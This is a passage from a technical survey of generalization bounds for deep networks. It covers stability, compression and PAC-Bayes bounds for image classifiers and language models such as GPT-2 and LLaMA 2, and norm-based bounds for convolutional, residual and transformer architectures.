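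Networks can represent parity functions, and SGD provably learns suitable subsets of them with some specially designed architectures. For a version with 11 labels instead of two, an estimator is off by about 0.45 with a probability of at least 0.4, which is hardly better than flipping a coin between the two possible errors. Parity functions are an extreme case, however, because a wrong one predicts no better than guessing, whereas an image classifier can be partly right.

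### Stability as a dividing line

*Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) looks for properties of an algorithm that determine whether a tight bound is possible. It measures how accurate an estimator is on average over a given collection of distributions. Its negative results concern algorithms that always return a function from some favored set when one fits the data. Suppose the favored functions are nearly orthogonal, meaning that any two agree on about half of all inputs, as parity functions do. If the set is large enough relative to the number of examples, there are distributions for which every estimator is off by nearly 1/4 with probability at least 0.16.

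Another theorem uses the VC dimension d. If the number of examples is below a small constant times √d, the class contains a favored set for which every estimator is off by at least 1/4 with probability at least 1/6. For d = 1,000,000, this covers at most a few hundred examples, far fewer than the earlier limit of d/2. Gastpar and colleagues list the range between √d and d as an open problem.

Gastpar and colleagues' positive result concerns stability, which *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) describes as probably the only widely used technique for proving generalization bounds apart from uniform convergence. They remove several training examples, rather than changing one as in uniform stability, and prove that if the loss changes little enough, the algorithm has a tight bound for the distributions in question. This could work because the removed examples can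 serve as a test set. If the loss is almost the same as after training on all the examples, the test result is also a good estimate for the function learned from all of them.

The parity learner is very unstable because removing one example can change its answer on half of all inputs. More generally, Gastpar and colleagues relate the existence of a tight bound to how much the algorithm's loss still varies once the training set is known. For some training sets in the parity example, the loss is 0 or 1/2 with equal probability, so its standard deviation is 1/4. If the training set practically determines the loss, an accurate estimate exists, though it may be hard to compute. Neither result shows whether SGD on a particular architecture and kind of data is stable enough for a tight bound to exist.

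### Assuming something about both data and algorithm

The theorems still allow tight bounds for a specific algorithm on a specific kind of data. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* recommends that anyone who proposes a bound for overparameterized models name the distributions for which it should be tight, or state assumptions about the algorithm that rule out the trade-off.

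Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks*, make assumptions of both kinds. They consider a fully connected network with smooth activation functions, trained by gradient descent on the squared loss. If the network is wide enough, it behaves almost like a linear predictor with a fixed set of features, namely the gradients of the score with respect to the weights at the start of training. The neural tangent kernel describes this linear model in the limit of infinite width. Zhou, Wang and colleagues prove that the trained network stays close to the linear model, then use known guarantees for the latter. The excess error falls at the rate

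n^(−2β/(2β + γ)),

up to logarithmic factors. Here β measures how smooth the true function is in terms of the kernel, and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how rich the kernel's class of functions is. The result requires 2β + γ to be greater than 1. The rate is minimax optimal, which means that no method can guarantee a faster one for all problems that meet the same conditions.

For gradient descent, the required width is on the order of

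C^L · d · n^((2β + 4)/(2β + γ)),

where L is the number of hidden layers, d is now the number of input coordinates, and C depends on the activation function. With β = 1/2 and γ = 1, the excess error falls like 1/√n, but the width has to grow like n^2.5. For 50,000 examples, this is about 560 billion units per layer, before multiplying by d and C^L. A smoother true function reduces the exponent, but never to 1 or below. CIFAR10 images have 3,072 coordinates, so even in the best case the formula calls for more than 150 million units per layer, leaving out constants. SGD needs still wider layers.

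The theorem also keeps the output layer fixed and stops training after a number of steps that depends on β and γ. With β = 1/2 and γ = 1, that is on the order of √n steps, or about 220 for 50,000 examples, so the theorem does not describe a network trained until it fits noisy labels. The right number of steps also depends on a smoothness that nobody knows for photographs. The theorem gives a rate at which the error falls if the assumptions hold, but it does not give a number one could compute for a trained network.

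## How do the bounds that do come out below 1 work?

Some bounds fall below 1 for real trained networks. They depend on how few bits can describe the trained network, or on how much probability a distribution fixed before training gives to networks that behave like it. A network with more weights can therefore have a smaller bound than one with fewer. None of these bounds multiplies the norms of the layers.

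### Short descriptions get more weight

The finite-class bound gives every classifier in the class H the same chance of breaking its inequality, δ/|H|. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, prove a version with unequal chances. Before seeing the data, give each classifier h a probability P(h), so that the probabilities add up to at most 1. Then let h break its inequality with probability P(h)δ. Hoeffding's inequality turns this into exp(−2nt²) = P(h)δ, where t is the gap we allow h, and solving for t gives

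gap of h ≤ √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

The chances of failure add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ every classifier satisfies its own inequality.

A compression bound gets P from a code that writes every network as a string of bits, with no string being the beginning of another. If we toss a fair coin for each bit, we produce a particular string of length ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ). No sequence of tosses can begin with two of the strings, so these probabilities add up to at most 1. We can therefore set P(h) = 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of the string for h, which makes ln(1/P(h)) about 0.69ℓ. An ordinary compressed file may be the beginning of another, but fixing this adds only about 2 log₂ ℓ bits.

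With 50,000 training examples, a network that compresses to 1,000 bytes has a generalization gap of at most about 0.24. For one that needs 100,000 bytes, the bound is 2.4. Both networks could have the same architecture and a million weights. The compressed size doesn't include anything fixed before seeing the data, such as the architecture and the random initial weights, which a seed can regenerate. It does include every choice made afterward, so picking the best of eight settings adds three bits.

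The bound also handles random labels correctly. A network that reproduces 50,000 random labels from ten classes must encode those labels, because anyone with the network and the images could recover them. For almost every labeling, encoding the labels takes at least about 166,000 bits, which makes the bound at least 1.07.

### Image classifiers

In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained an informative bound for networks with many more weights than training examples. They trained a network with about 471,000 weights and one hidden layer of 600 units to distinguish the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, using 55,000 MNIST images. They then added Gaussian noise to every weight and used gradient descent to minimize a PAC-Bayes bound directly, adjusting the weights and the amount of noise on each one.

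The optimized noisy network had a test error of 3.4%, and the bound was 16.1%. Its divergence from the prior was about 5,100 nats (7,400 bits), or one bit for every 63 weights. On random labels the bound was about 135%. The guarantee does not cover the original network without noise, which had a test error of 1.8%.

Wenda Zhou and coauthors applied the approach to ImageNet in 2019 by removing and rounding weights until the network could be encoded in few bits. Their bound on the error was 96.5%, compared with 99.9% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. In 2022 Sanae Lotfi and coauthors lowered the bound to 93.5% and obtained 58.2% on CIFAR10. They trained only a short list of numbers, which a fixed random matrix converts into changes to all the weights.

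The 2022 bounds fell to 40.9% on ImageNet and 16.6% on CIFAR10 when the prior used part of the training data. For example, one can train a network on half of the examples, continue training on the other half, and encode only the changes made in the second stage. The bound is valid if it uses only the training error on the second half. But if those changes take no bits to encode, the second half is a held-out test set for the network trained on the first. A small bound of this kind may therefore do little to explain why the first stage worked.

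### Language models, one document at a time

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the cross-entropy on the actual next token, averaged over the text and measured in bits (base-2 logarithms). A loss of 4 bits corresponds to a typical probability of 1 in 16 for that token.

The compression bound requires independent examples and a loss with an upper limit. Tokens in the same document are not independent, so Lotfi and colleagues count each document as one example. The loss has no upper limit because the model can give the actual token a probability close to zero, so they mix the model's predictions with a small share α of uniform guessing. For GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, α = 0.1 confines the loss to a range of 18.8 bits and raises it by at most 0.15 bits per token. The bound on the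 gap is then multiplied by 18.8.

To shorten the description, they trained GPT-2 from scratch with SubLoRA. This method changes some weight matrices only by adding a product of two thin matrices, whose entries it generates from a much shorter list of trainable numbers. They then rounded these numbers to a few levels and compressed the result. A list of 50,000 numbers with 17 levels each would take at most about 205,000 bits. With the roughly 8 million documents in OpenWebText, the gap would then be at most about 1.8 bits.

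| How GPT-2 (124 million weights) was trained | Bound, bits per token | Measured validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| Thin matrices only | 13.09 | 11.21 |
| Random list only | 14.59 | 13.85 |
| Ordinary training, rounded afterwards | 70.76 | 4.35 |

Uniform guessing has a loss of 15.62 bits, so the first three bounds are informative. The first is also quite close to the measured loss of the model it covers. But that model gives the actual next token a typical probability of about 1 in 1,500, compared with 1 in 20 for the ordinary model, and it often writes ungrammatical text.

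Lotfi and colleagues give weak evidence for their further claim that larger models have better bounds, which would be remarkable because the training set stayed the same. Four larger versions, with up to 849 million weights, had bounds between 11.95 and 12.10 bits, an improvement of at most 0.17 bits. The bound on how often the correct token is missing from the model's top 100 guesses got slightly worse in all four. They searched fewer settings for the larger models, so better bounds may exist.

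Their fine-tuning experiment found a much larger difference. On a task of recognizing duplicate questions, the error bound was 35.3% when they started from a pretrained GPT-2 and 71.7% from random weights. Random guessing gives 50% error. After pretraining, the rest of the task could be described in few bits, though the bound does not explain how pretraining made this possible.

### One token at a time

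Counting each document as one data point wastes most of the data, because OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) gives a bound that uses every token. For a fixed model, the proof considers the difference at each position between the average loss over all the tokens that could have followed the context and the loss on the actual next token. This difference is zero on average whatever text came before, so the running total is a martingale. Azuma's inequality bounds this total just as Hoeffding's inequality bounds a sum of independent quantities, and the rest of the proof is the same.

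When each token counted as an example, the bound for SubLoRA fell to 10.49 bits. The larger sample also made heavy compression unnecessary. Rounding the public GPT-2's weights after training was enough to bring its bound to 7.61 bits, and the rounded model still writes fluent text. For Meta's LLaMA 2 models, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues used 1.2 trillion tokens and versions with about 2 bits per weight.

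| Model | Weights | Bound, bits per token | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 8.50 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 | 774 million | 10.47 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA 2 | 7 billion | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA 2 | 13 billion | 4.52 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA 2 | 70 billion | 6.14 | 14.97 |

(Their summary table gives 6.39 for the largest model, but that figure seems to belong to its chat version.)

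The bounds get worse as the LLaMA models grow, even though the larger models had lower training losses, because the bound on the generalization gap rises by more than the training loss falls. At 2 bits per weight, 7 billion weights take 14 billion bits. With a loss range of about 18 bits, the gap is then roughly at most 18 · √(0.69 · 14 billion/2.4 trillion), or about 1.1 bits. For 70 billion weights, this limit is √10 times as large, or about 3.6 bits.

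The claim that the bounds predict performance on other tasks needs qualifying. Across four sizes of GPT-2, Lotfi and colleagues report correlations of 97.9% with accuracy and 99.1% with perplexity (another measure of prediction loss). But they used an estimate of the loss that the theorem bounds, not the bound itself. That loss fell as the models got larger, while the bound rose.

The theorem also covers only contexts that occur in the training text. It bounds the loss on next tokens redrawn after those contexts. Lotfi and colleagues reply that many different tokens could follow most contexts, so a model cannot do well on redrawn tokens just by memorizing the ones it saw.

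They also showed that the bound certifies more than word frequencies. They computed the same bound for Markov chains, which predict the next token from counts of how often it followed the last k tokens. The bounds were 11.3, 10.5, 15.3 and 22.4 bits for k = 0, 1, 2 and 4, rising after k = 1 because the tables of counts quickly become long. GPT-2 models limited to the same contexts had bounds of 13.9, 11.1, 9.0 and 7.9 bits. But extending the context from 4 to 1,024 tokens lowered the bound only to 7.6, so the bound barely reflects the use of long contexts.

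### When the data grow with the model

Developers usually train larger models on more text. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, 2025) study models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing. At a fixed ratio, the model's size in bits per training token stays the same as the model grows, if each weight takes the same number of bits.

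They also replace Azuma's inequality with one that takes into account how much the losses vary. Let C be the length of the model's description in nats (0.69 times its length in bits) divided by the number of tokens. Azuma's inequality gives a main term proportional to √C, while theirs is proportional to C, which is smaller when C is well below 1. For a vocabulary of V tokens, they limit the amount by which the test loss of the rounded and smoothed model exceeds the training loss of the original to

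C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + the loss added by rounding,

where Σ measures the variation of the losses and √(2C) pays for the mixing with uniform guesses.

Their example has 3 bits per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000, which makes C about 1/9. The four terms are then about 1.2, 0.03, 0.47 and 0.1 nats, or 1.8 in total. Adding the training loss of about 2 nats gives a bound of about 3.8. The bound is informative because uniform guessing has a loss of about 11.

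They tested this on Pythia, a family of language models whose training data and intermediate versions are public. The variation of the losses and the increase in loss from rounding to 4 bits both fell as the models grew. But these terms contribute only a fraction of a nat, and the two largest terms did not change. So most of the gap the bound allows stays the same at every size, unless larger models need fewer bits per weight.

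Finzi and colleagues give a separate argument that they do. Suppose a sender wants to transmit the training text to a receiver who has the same untrained network and the same training program. The sender encodes the first token using the network's predictions, which takes as many bits as the network's loss on that token. Both sides then train on the token, the sender encodes the next one with the updated network, and so on. At the end the receiver has the text and the trained network, and the total number of bits sent is the area under the training loss curve. Subtracting the bits needed to send the text using the finished network leaves an estimate of the information in the network itself.

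This estimate grew roughly as the square root of the number of weights, while the number of tokens grew in proportion to the weights, so the information per token falls with scale. At the sizes tested, this description was still longer than a list of the rounded weights, and the two would become equal only at 20 to 30 billion weights. The estimate is also not a strict upper limit, because it subtracts the length of the text when sent with the finished network. A shorter way to send that text might exist, and subtracting a smaller length would give a higher estimate of the information in the network.

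### How often does a random network fit?

The bound of Valle-Pérez and Louis does not need a compressed network. Like the earlier calculation for networks drawn at random, it uses a probability p, but here p is the chance that a network with random weights labels all n training examples correctly. If we draw a network at random from those that fit, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the training set and 1 − γ over the draw,

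−ln(1 − test error) < ( ln(1/p) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ) ) / (n − 1).

This PAC-Bayes bound uses the distribution of random networks as its prior and the same distribution, restricted to networks that fit the training data, as its posterior. The divergence between the two is exactly ln(1/p), where p is the probability that a random network fits the data. The bound compares functions instead of weights, so it does not get larger when many different weight settings compute the same function.

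If n = 10,000, δ = γ = 0.01 and ln(1/p) = 1,000, the test error is below 9.7%. For random labels in two classes, a typical labeling has a probability of at most about 2^(−10,000), so ln(1/p) is about 6,900 and the bound is about 50%, which is the error of guessing.

The quantity ln(1/p) is also roughly the sum of the test errors on the learning curve at all sample sizes up to n. Among the random networks that fit the first m examples, the share that get the next one wrong is on average their test error, so each new example multiplies p by roughly one minus that error. The sum resembles the area under the loss curve that Finzi and colleagues use. Valle-Pérez and Louis prove that if the error falls like n^(−a), with a between 0 and 1, the bound falls at the same rate. Under a further condition on how much the error varies, the bound ends up 1/(1 − a) times the error, or twice the error for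 a = 1/2.

They judge bounds by seven tests and apply them both to their own bound and to published margin bounds based on norms.

| Does the bound… | Norm-based margin bounds | Random-function bound |
|---|---|---|
| rise with the difficulty of the data? | Yes, in limited tests | Yes |
| fall correctly with more data? | Mixed | Yes |
| follow differences between architectures? | Mixed; proposed bounds grow with depth | Yes, except for width |
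| follow differences between optimizers? | Often in the wrong direction | No |
| give an informative value? | No | Yes |
| take reasonable time to compute? | Yes | Partly |
| come with a proof that covers the case? | Yes | Partly |

Their experiments covered 19 architectures and five image datasets, each reduced to two classes. On 1,000 images of Japanese characters, the bound correctly ranked a convolutional network with average pooling first, one with max pooling second, and one without pooling last. (Pooling replaces neighboring outputs with their average or maximum.) On MNIST, the bound closely followed the change in error as they added layers. For modern architectures trained on 15,000 images, including several ResNets and DenseNets, the bound clearly correlated with test error. These architectures differed little in error, though, and Valle-Pérez and Louis could not determine whether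 the bound's remaining mistakes came from the theory or from their approximations.

The calculation relies on substantial approximations. Because random draws cannot estimate such a small p, Valle-Pérez and Louis treat the network as infinitely wide, which makes the outputs of a random network on the training images jointly Gaussian. They estimate the covariances by sampling random networks, then use expectation propagation to approximate the probability that every output has the correct sign. Expectation propagation seems to introduce systematic errors. Because the calculation assumes infinite width, it also cannot show any effect of width. The amount of computation grows with the cube of n, which limits the calculation to about 100,000 examples.

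The theorem covers networks drawn at random from those that fit the training data, not networks trained by SGD. Valle-Pérez and Louis cite experiments in which SGD finds a given function about as often as random sampling does. If this holds only roughly, the bound can still predict which architectures do better, but its values are not guarantees for the trained networks.

### A guarantee for the network itself

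Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, obtain rigorous guarantees for an unmodified network by comparing it with a surrogate, a second model that has a good bound of its own. If the original network is wrong on an input, either the surrogate is wrong too or the two disagree. Therefore

error of the network ≤ error of the surrogate + probability that they disagree.

Estimating the disagreement requires fresh inputs but no labels. The method places no restrictions on how anyone built or trained the original network.

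They tested it on a ResNet-18 with a test error of 5.84% on CIFAR10. The norm-based bound of Galanti and colleagues for the same network was 3.8 × 10²¹%.

| Surrogate | Its test error | Bound on its error | Bound on the original network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed network | 14.95% | 20.15% | 35.06% |
| Noisy network with a PAC-Bayes bound | 11.33% | 14.04% | 28.13% |

In both cases the disagreement adds more than 14 percentage points. The compressed surrogate started from a network trained on half of the training set, and the later changes took only about 30 bytes to describe. Bazinet and colleagues found that the bound was best when the later training improved the network little or not at all. This is close to the extreme case of a prior trained on part of the data, in which the bound is nearly a test-set result.

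They openly used a test set to get their tightest bound, 17.36%. They trained the surrogate network on a random part of the training data and measured its error on the rest. When they instead chose the training examples by usefulness, the best bound was 57.13%.

Bazinet and colleagues set aside about 9,000 CIFAR10 images to measure disagreement. These images have labels, so testing the original network on them directly would have given a much better guarantee with little extra work. It would have bounded the network's error at about 6.5%, with the same 99% confidence. The surrogate method is useful when new inputs are plentiful but labels are expensive.

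It can also guarantee that a replacement behaves like the original, even when neither has an informative bound. For two language models that classify product reviews, Bazinet and colleagues showed that versions with 4 bits per weight have error rates at most about 2 percentage points higher than those of the originals.

### Is a small bound an explanation?

For language models too, a test set gives a much tighter guarantee. If the ordinary GPT-2's loss of 4.35 bits were measured on 10,000 held-out documents, smoothing with α = 0.1 and applying Hoeffding's inequality would guarantee a loss of at most about 4.7 bits with 95% confidence. The compression bound that treats documents as examples guarantees only a loss of at most 12.12 bits, and it applies to a much worse model.

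Lotfi and colleagues, who defend compression bounds, say they want to understand why models do not overfit during training. Unlike a held-out score, a compression bound gives a reason: a model with a short description could hardly have fitted so much data by luck.

Andrew Gordon Wilson, a coauthor of all three papers on language models, argues most broadly for this view in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025). Wilson argues that fitting random labels, benign overfitting and double descent (test error that falls, rises and falls again as models grow) also occur in much simpler models. For example, a high-degree polynomial can fit noise exactly and still generalize on structured data if training penalizes its higher powers more strongly. Wilson generally recommends allowing a very flexible class of functions but preferring the simple ones that fit the data. PAC-Bayes and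 compression bounds already apply to this approach because they depend on the solution found, not on the size of the class.

These bounds are a good answer to the argument that a class able to fit random labels cannot come with a useful guarantee. But they don't explain why training finds solutions with short descriptions. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that they infer low complexity from the shape of the training curve without explaining why it has that shape. Lotfi and colleagues likewise say it is unclear what makes larger models more compressible.

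The bounds also explain only the part of a network's performance that remains after compression. SubLoRA's loss was about 6 bits higher than ordinary GPT-2's, and the document-level theorem does not account for this difference. The token-level bounds have much less of this problem, since they cover models that people could use. But for a fixed collection of text they rank the largest models last, so they do not explain why those models are better.

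Someone choosing between architectures needs a bound that is sensitive to small differences between them. Finzi and colleagues think a bound that captures these differences and can be written as a short formula is "likely impossible", and they aim for general understanding instead. The random-function bound did track some of these differences, but computing it requires sampling many random networks and doing an amount of computation that grows with the cube of the number of training examples.

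## What do the bounds say about convolutions, skip connections and attention?

Norm-based bounds take little compute to evaluate, and their formulas include design choices such as filter size and input length. Theorists have adapted them to convolutional networks and to transformers, the attention-based networks behind current language models. The adapted bounds are often lower by many orders of magnitude, but most are still far above 1, and a lower value may reflect a better proof rather than a better network.

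### One filter, a thousand positions

To apply a theorem about fully connected networks to a convolutional layer, we have to write the layer as one large matrix. *Generalization Bounds for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Lin and Zhang, 2019) gives the example of a 2 × 2 filter that moves over a 3 × 4 image one step at a time. The filter fits in six positions, so the matrix has six rows, one for each position, and 12 columns, one for each pixel. Each row contains the same four weights in different columns, with zeros elsewhere, so the matrix's Frobenius norm is √6, or about 2.4, times that of the filter.

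Repeating a filter at 1,024 positions makes a layer's Frobenius norm √1,024 = 32 times as large. The bound of Golowich and colleagues multiplies the layers' Frobenius norms, so five such layers inflate the product by 32⁵, or about 3 × 10⁷. Repetition inflates the covering bound of Bartlett and colleagues less. It makes the sum of a layer's row lengths 1,024 times as large, but that sum enters a correction that adds up over layers, so the correction grows by a factor of at most 1,024 in total. Repeating a 3 × 3 filter makes a layer's spectral norm at most √9 = 3 times as large, because each pixel lies in at most nine 3 × 3 patches.

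*Norm-based generalisation bounds for multi-class convolutional neural networks* (Ledent, Mustafa and colleagues, 2019) removed most of the remaining inflation by treating the patches as the data. A filter is a linear function of a patch, so 50,000 images with 1,024 patches each provide about 51 million inputs for it. A cover has to approximate the filter on all of them, but the logarithm of the cover's size grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, which rises from 10.8 to 17.8 when patches replace images. Each filter therefore enters the bound only once, however many patches the layer applies it to.

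The number of positions does not disappear from the formula entirely. For a network with one convolutional and one fully connected layer, the main term for the convolution is

(largest norm of a patch) · (size of the filters) · √w · (largest norm of an output row) / γ,

where w is the number of positions left after pooling, and the size of the filters is their distance from initialization. Suppose all the pixels of a 32 × 32 image have equal norms. A 3 × 3 patch then has 3/32 of the image's norm. Without pooling, w is 1,024, and √w times the patch norm is three times the image's norm. Pooling down to 64 positions lowers this to 0.75, so the bound is lower for a network with more pooling if the norms stay the same.

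Philip Long and Hanie Sedghi posted a different solution on the same day, published in 2020 as *Generalization bounds for deep convolutional neural networks*. They count weights, and each weight of a filter counts once. As Galanti and colleagues summarize it, their bound is roughly

√( number of weights · (sum of the filters' norms + ln(1/γ)) / n ),

which contains a sum of norms instead of a product.

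A convolutional layer with 64 filters of size 3 × 3 that reads 64 channels has 36,864 weights. On a 32 × 32 grid, a fully connected layer with the same inputs and outputs would have 4.3 billion. With 50,000 examples, the square root of weights over examples is 0.86 for the convolutional layer and 293 for the fully connected one. But for all of ResNet-50, which has roughly 23 million weights, it is 21. The comparison between layers also assumes that the fully connected layer needs as many units as the convolutional one. In the random-label experiments, the perceptron with one hidden layer had fewer weights than Inception but a much larger generalization gap.

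### Local connections without shared weights

Both solutions need the positions to share their weights. Galanti and colleagues asked whether local connections alone would be enough, and adapted the peeling argument to a network in which every position may have its own filter. A unit that reads k positions receives k signals, and their combined length is at most √k times that of the longest. The proof can therefore follow the worst position in each layer, at the cost of a factor √k, instead of adding up all the positions. The result is

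Rad ≤ (ρ/√n) · (1 + √(2L ln(2k))) · √(k₁k₂⋯k_L) · b,

where ρ is the product over the layers of the largest filter norm at any position, kᵢ is the number of positions that each unit in layer i reads, k is the largest of these, and b is the typical norm of the brightest pixel location. Only the largest filter norm in each layer matters, so the value is the same whether or not the filters are identical.

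The kernel-size factor, which is the square root of the product of the kᵢ, can be harmless. If each unit reads two positions and no two units in a layer share an input, the product of the kᵢ equals the number of pixels, so the factor times the norm b of a single pixel is about the norm of the whole image. Overlapping 3 × 3 patches, however, multiply the factor by 3 at every layer. On a 32 × 32 image with equal pixels, the factor times b is about 2.5 times the image's norm for four layers, 1,800 times for ten and 10⁸ times for twenty.

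Designers face a choice between two 3 × 3 layers and a single 5 × 5 layer, which cover the same 5 × 5 region. If all the filters have norm 1, the kernel factor is 9 for the two small layers and 5 for the large one, so the norm-based bound is lower for the large layer. A bound that counts weights is lower for the two small layers, because they have 18 weights for each pair of input and output channels, while the large layer has 25.

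Galanti and colleagues conclude that local connections, not weight sharing, are critical to the success of convolutional networks. Their theorem doesn't establish this. Their bound is the same with and without sharing, but other valid bounds depend on the number of weights. In the 64-channel layer above, giving each position its own filters raises that number from 36,864 to about 38 million, which makes a weight-counting bound 32 times as large. Neither bound can be used to work out how much sharing changes the actual generalization gap.

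### Is the convolutional bound almost informative?

Galanti and colleagues describe their bounds as "almost non-vacuous" on simple problems. They trained two convolutional networks to distinguish two classes of synthetic images that resemble CIFAR10, using up to 182,394 images and 5,000 passes through the data. They limited ρ by training with the squared loss and constrained norms.

| Training images | Layers | ρ/√n | Generalization gap | Test error |
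|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 2.60 | 0.074 | 0.087 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 8.34 | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.68 | 0.013 | 0.048 |
| 10,000 | 6 | 2.98 | 0.014 | 0.032 |
| 182,394 | 5 | 0.15 | 0.003 | 0.026 |
| 182,394 | 6 | 0.61 | 0.002 | 0.019 |

The ratio ρ/√n falls below 1, but the bound multiplies it by other factors. For the five-layer network, the depth factor is at least 6.4, and four layers of 3 × 3 filters contribute a factor of 3⁴ = 81. If the pixels have a norm of about 1, these factors raise the complexity term for the largest training set from 0.15 to nearly 80. With the same ρ, it would take about a billion images to bring the term down to 1.

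In further experiments on MNIST, both the ratio and the generalization gap generally fell as Galanti and colleagues added layers. A designer would want this trend from a bound, but Jiang and colleagues found the reverse for spectral bounds. However, the plotted ratio leaves out the kernel factor, which each added 3 × 3 layer multiplies by 3, so the full bound falls only if ρ shrinks by more than a factor of 3 per layer.

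The later, published version, *Norm-based Generalization Bounds for Sparse Neural Networks* by Galanti, Xu and colleagues, extends the theorem to many classes and to any margin threshold. It calls the estimates "reasonably tight" but still relies on the same kind of training. Without such training, the values can be enormous, as Bazinet and colleagues found for a ResNet-18.

### Skip connections

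A residual block computes y = x + g(x), where x is the input and g is the residual branch. If g has a Lipschitz constant of at most s, its outputs for two inputs a distance D apart differ by at most sD. The skip connection passes the inputs through unchanged, so the block's outputs differ by at most (1 + s)D. For a branch of the form W₂ReLU(W₁x), we can take s to be the product of the spectral norms of W₁ and W₂.

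Whether this helps depends on the size of the branches. For 50 blocks, the product of the factors is about 2.7 if s = 0.02, 117 if s = 0.1, and 10¹⁵ if s = 1. A plain network of 50 layers with spectral norms of 1 has a lower product, 1. But a low product is of little use if the signal also fades, because the margins are then small. Fifty plain layers with spectral norms of 0.1 shrink every difference between inputs by a factor of at least 10⁵⁰. A residual block with s below 1 preserves at least a fraction 1 − s of any difference, so 50 blocks with s = 0.1 preserve at least 0.5%. A bound depends on the product divided by the margin, so the product alone does not determine which network has the better ratio.

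The correction term in the covering bound doesn't distinguish the two designs either. Consider a layer that computes ReLU((I + E)x), where I is the identity matrix. A designer can build in the identity as a skip connection, or training can find it as part of an ordinary weight matrix, but the function is the same. If we use the identity as the reference matrix, as Bartlett and colleagues suggest for residual networks, the bound is also the same. The residual network can have a lower bound only if training leaves E smaller with the skip connection, and the theorem doesn't cover training.

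Fengxiang He, Tongliang Liu and Dacheng Tao studied more general residual networks in *Why ResNet works? Residuals generalize* (2019). Their upper limit on the covering number is the same as for a plain chain with the same total number of weight matrices and nonlinearities. The extra connections therefore do not make the bound worse, but the result gives no reason to prefer a residual network to a plain one of equal depth. The path-norm bound of Gonon and colleagues also covers skip connections, but it was vacuous for the ResNets they tested.

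### Attention and the length of the input

A transformer reads a sequence of T tokens, each represented by a vector with h coordinates. For each token, an attention layer uses a matrix W_QK to compute a score for every token in the sequence. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The layer then averages the token vectors using these weights and multiplies the result by another matrix, W_V.

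If we put all T tokens into one matrix, its Frobenius norm grows like √T, and a bound that depends on this norm grows with it. *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by using the fact that attention averages. An average of vectors of norm at most 1 also has norm at most 1, however many there are. And if no score changes by more than ε, the attention weights change by at most 2ε in total, for any T. A cover therefore only has to limit the largest error on any token, not the sum of the errors. All the tokens share the same matrices, as the patches of an image share a filter, so the bound depends on sequence length only through ln(nT), where nT is the number of tokens in the training set.

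With a million training sequences, ln(nT) is about 20 for 512 tokens and 25.6 for 131,072. The bound on the gap contains the square root of this logarithm, so a context 256 times as long raises the bound by only 13%. This holds if the vectors that mark each token's position are fixed in advance. If the network learns them freely, the logarithm of the covering number may grow in proportion to T.

Edelman and colleagues tested the prediction by choosing three hidden positions in strings of random bits and labeling each string 1 if all three bits were 1. With 400 positions, there are about 10.6 million possible choices. Each label carries at most one bit, so any method needs at least about 23 examples, and doubling the length raises that minimum by only three. Transformers trained with typical settings needed more examples, but the number grew more slowly than the length. In one pair of runs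 with 400 positions, the transformer overfitted with 100 examples and found the rule with 200.

Trauger and Tewari (2023), in *Sequence Length Independent Norm-Based Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, removed sequence length from the bound altogether. They cover the matrices themselves rather than their outputs on the training tokens. If two matrices differ by at most ε in Frobenius norm, their outputs differ by at most ε on every token of norm 1, so the number of tokens no longer matters. Their bound replaces ln(nT) with ln(2h² + 1), which is about 14 for a width of 768. For 512-token sequences, this lowers the square root by only about 16%.

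Removing the dependence on sequence length involves a different norm. Their simplest version limits the sum of the absolute values of all the entries in a matrix, while Edelman and colleagues limit the sum of the Euclidean lengths of its columns. The first sum can be up to √h times as large as the second, or about 28 times for a width of 768, so the bound that doesn't depend on sequence length can still be the larger one for a real network.

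In a simulation, Trauger and Tewari trained a one-layer transformer on 300 strings, each labeled by the majority of nine hidden bits. Neither the generalization gap nor the total size of the weights showed a trend as string length rose from 20 to 200. This supports the assumption that the norms do not grow with length, at least for this task.

### Depth and width in transformers

Depth is a greater problem. The bound of Edelman and colleagues contains a factor that can grow like C^L, where L is the number of layers and C depends on the spectral norms. They state that the exponential growth disappears if the spectral norms are at most 1, but the detailed formula is less favorable. In the version that Trauger and Tewari write out, the factor for each layer with a ReLU is

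‖W_C‖ · ‖W_V‖ · (1 + 4‖W_QK‖),

where W_C is the matrix applied after the activation function. The 1 comes from changes in the tokens being averaged. The 4‖W_QK‖ comes from changes in the scores, because each score depends on two tokens and the softmax can double the effect. If all three norms are 1, the factor is 5, and eleven such layers multiply to about 49 million. To keep the factor at 1, the product of ‖W_C‖ and ‖W_V‖ would have to be at most one fifth.

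This formula requires the tokens to have norms of at most 1, which a simplified form of layer normalization ensures by shrinking any longer vector. Without this normalization, the dependence on the spectral norms would be worse, so in this case the theory supports using a component that practical transformers have. The bounds grow with the number of attention heads, which are separate copies of the mechanism working in parallel. For a single layer, Trauger and Tewari's bound is proportional to the number of heads.

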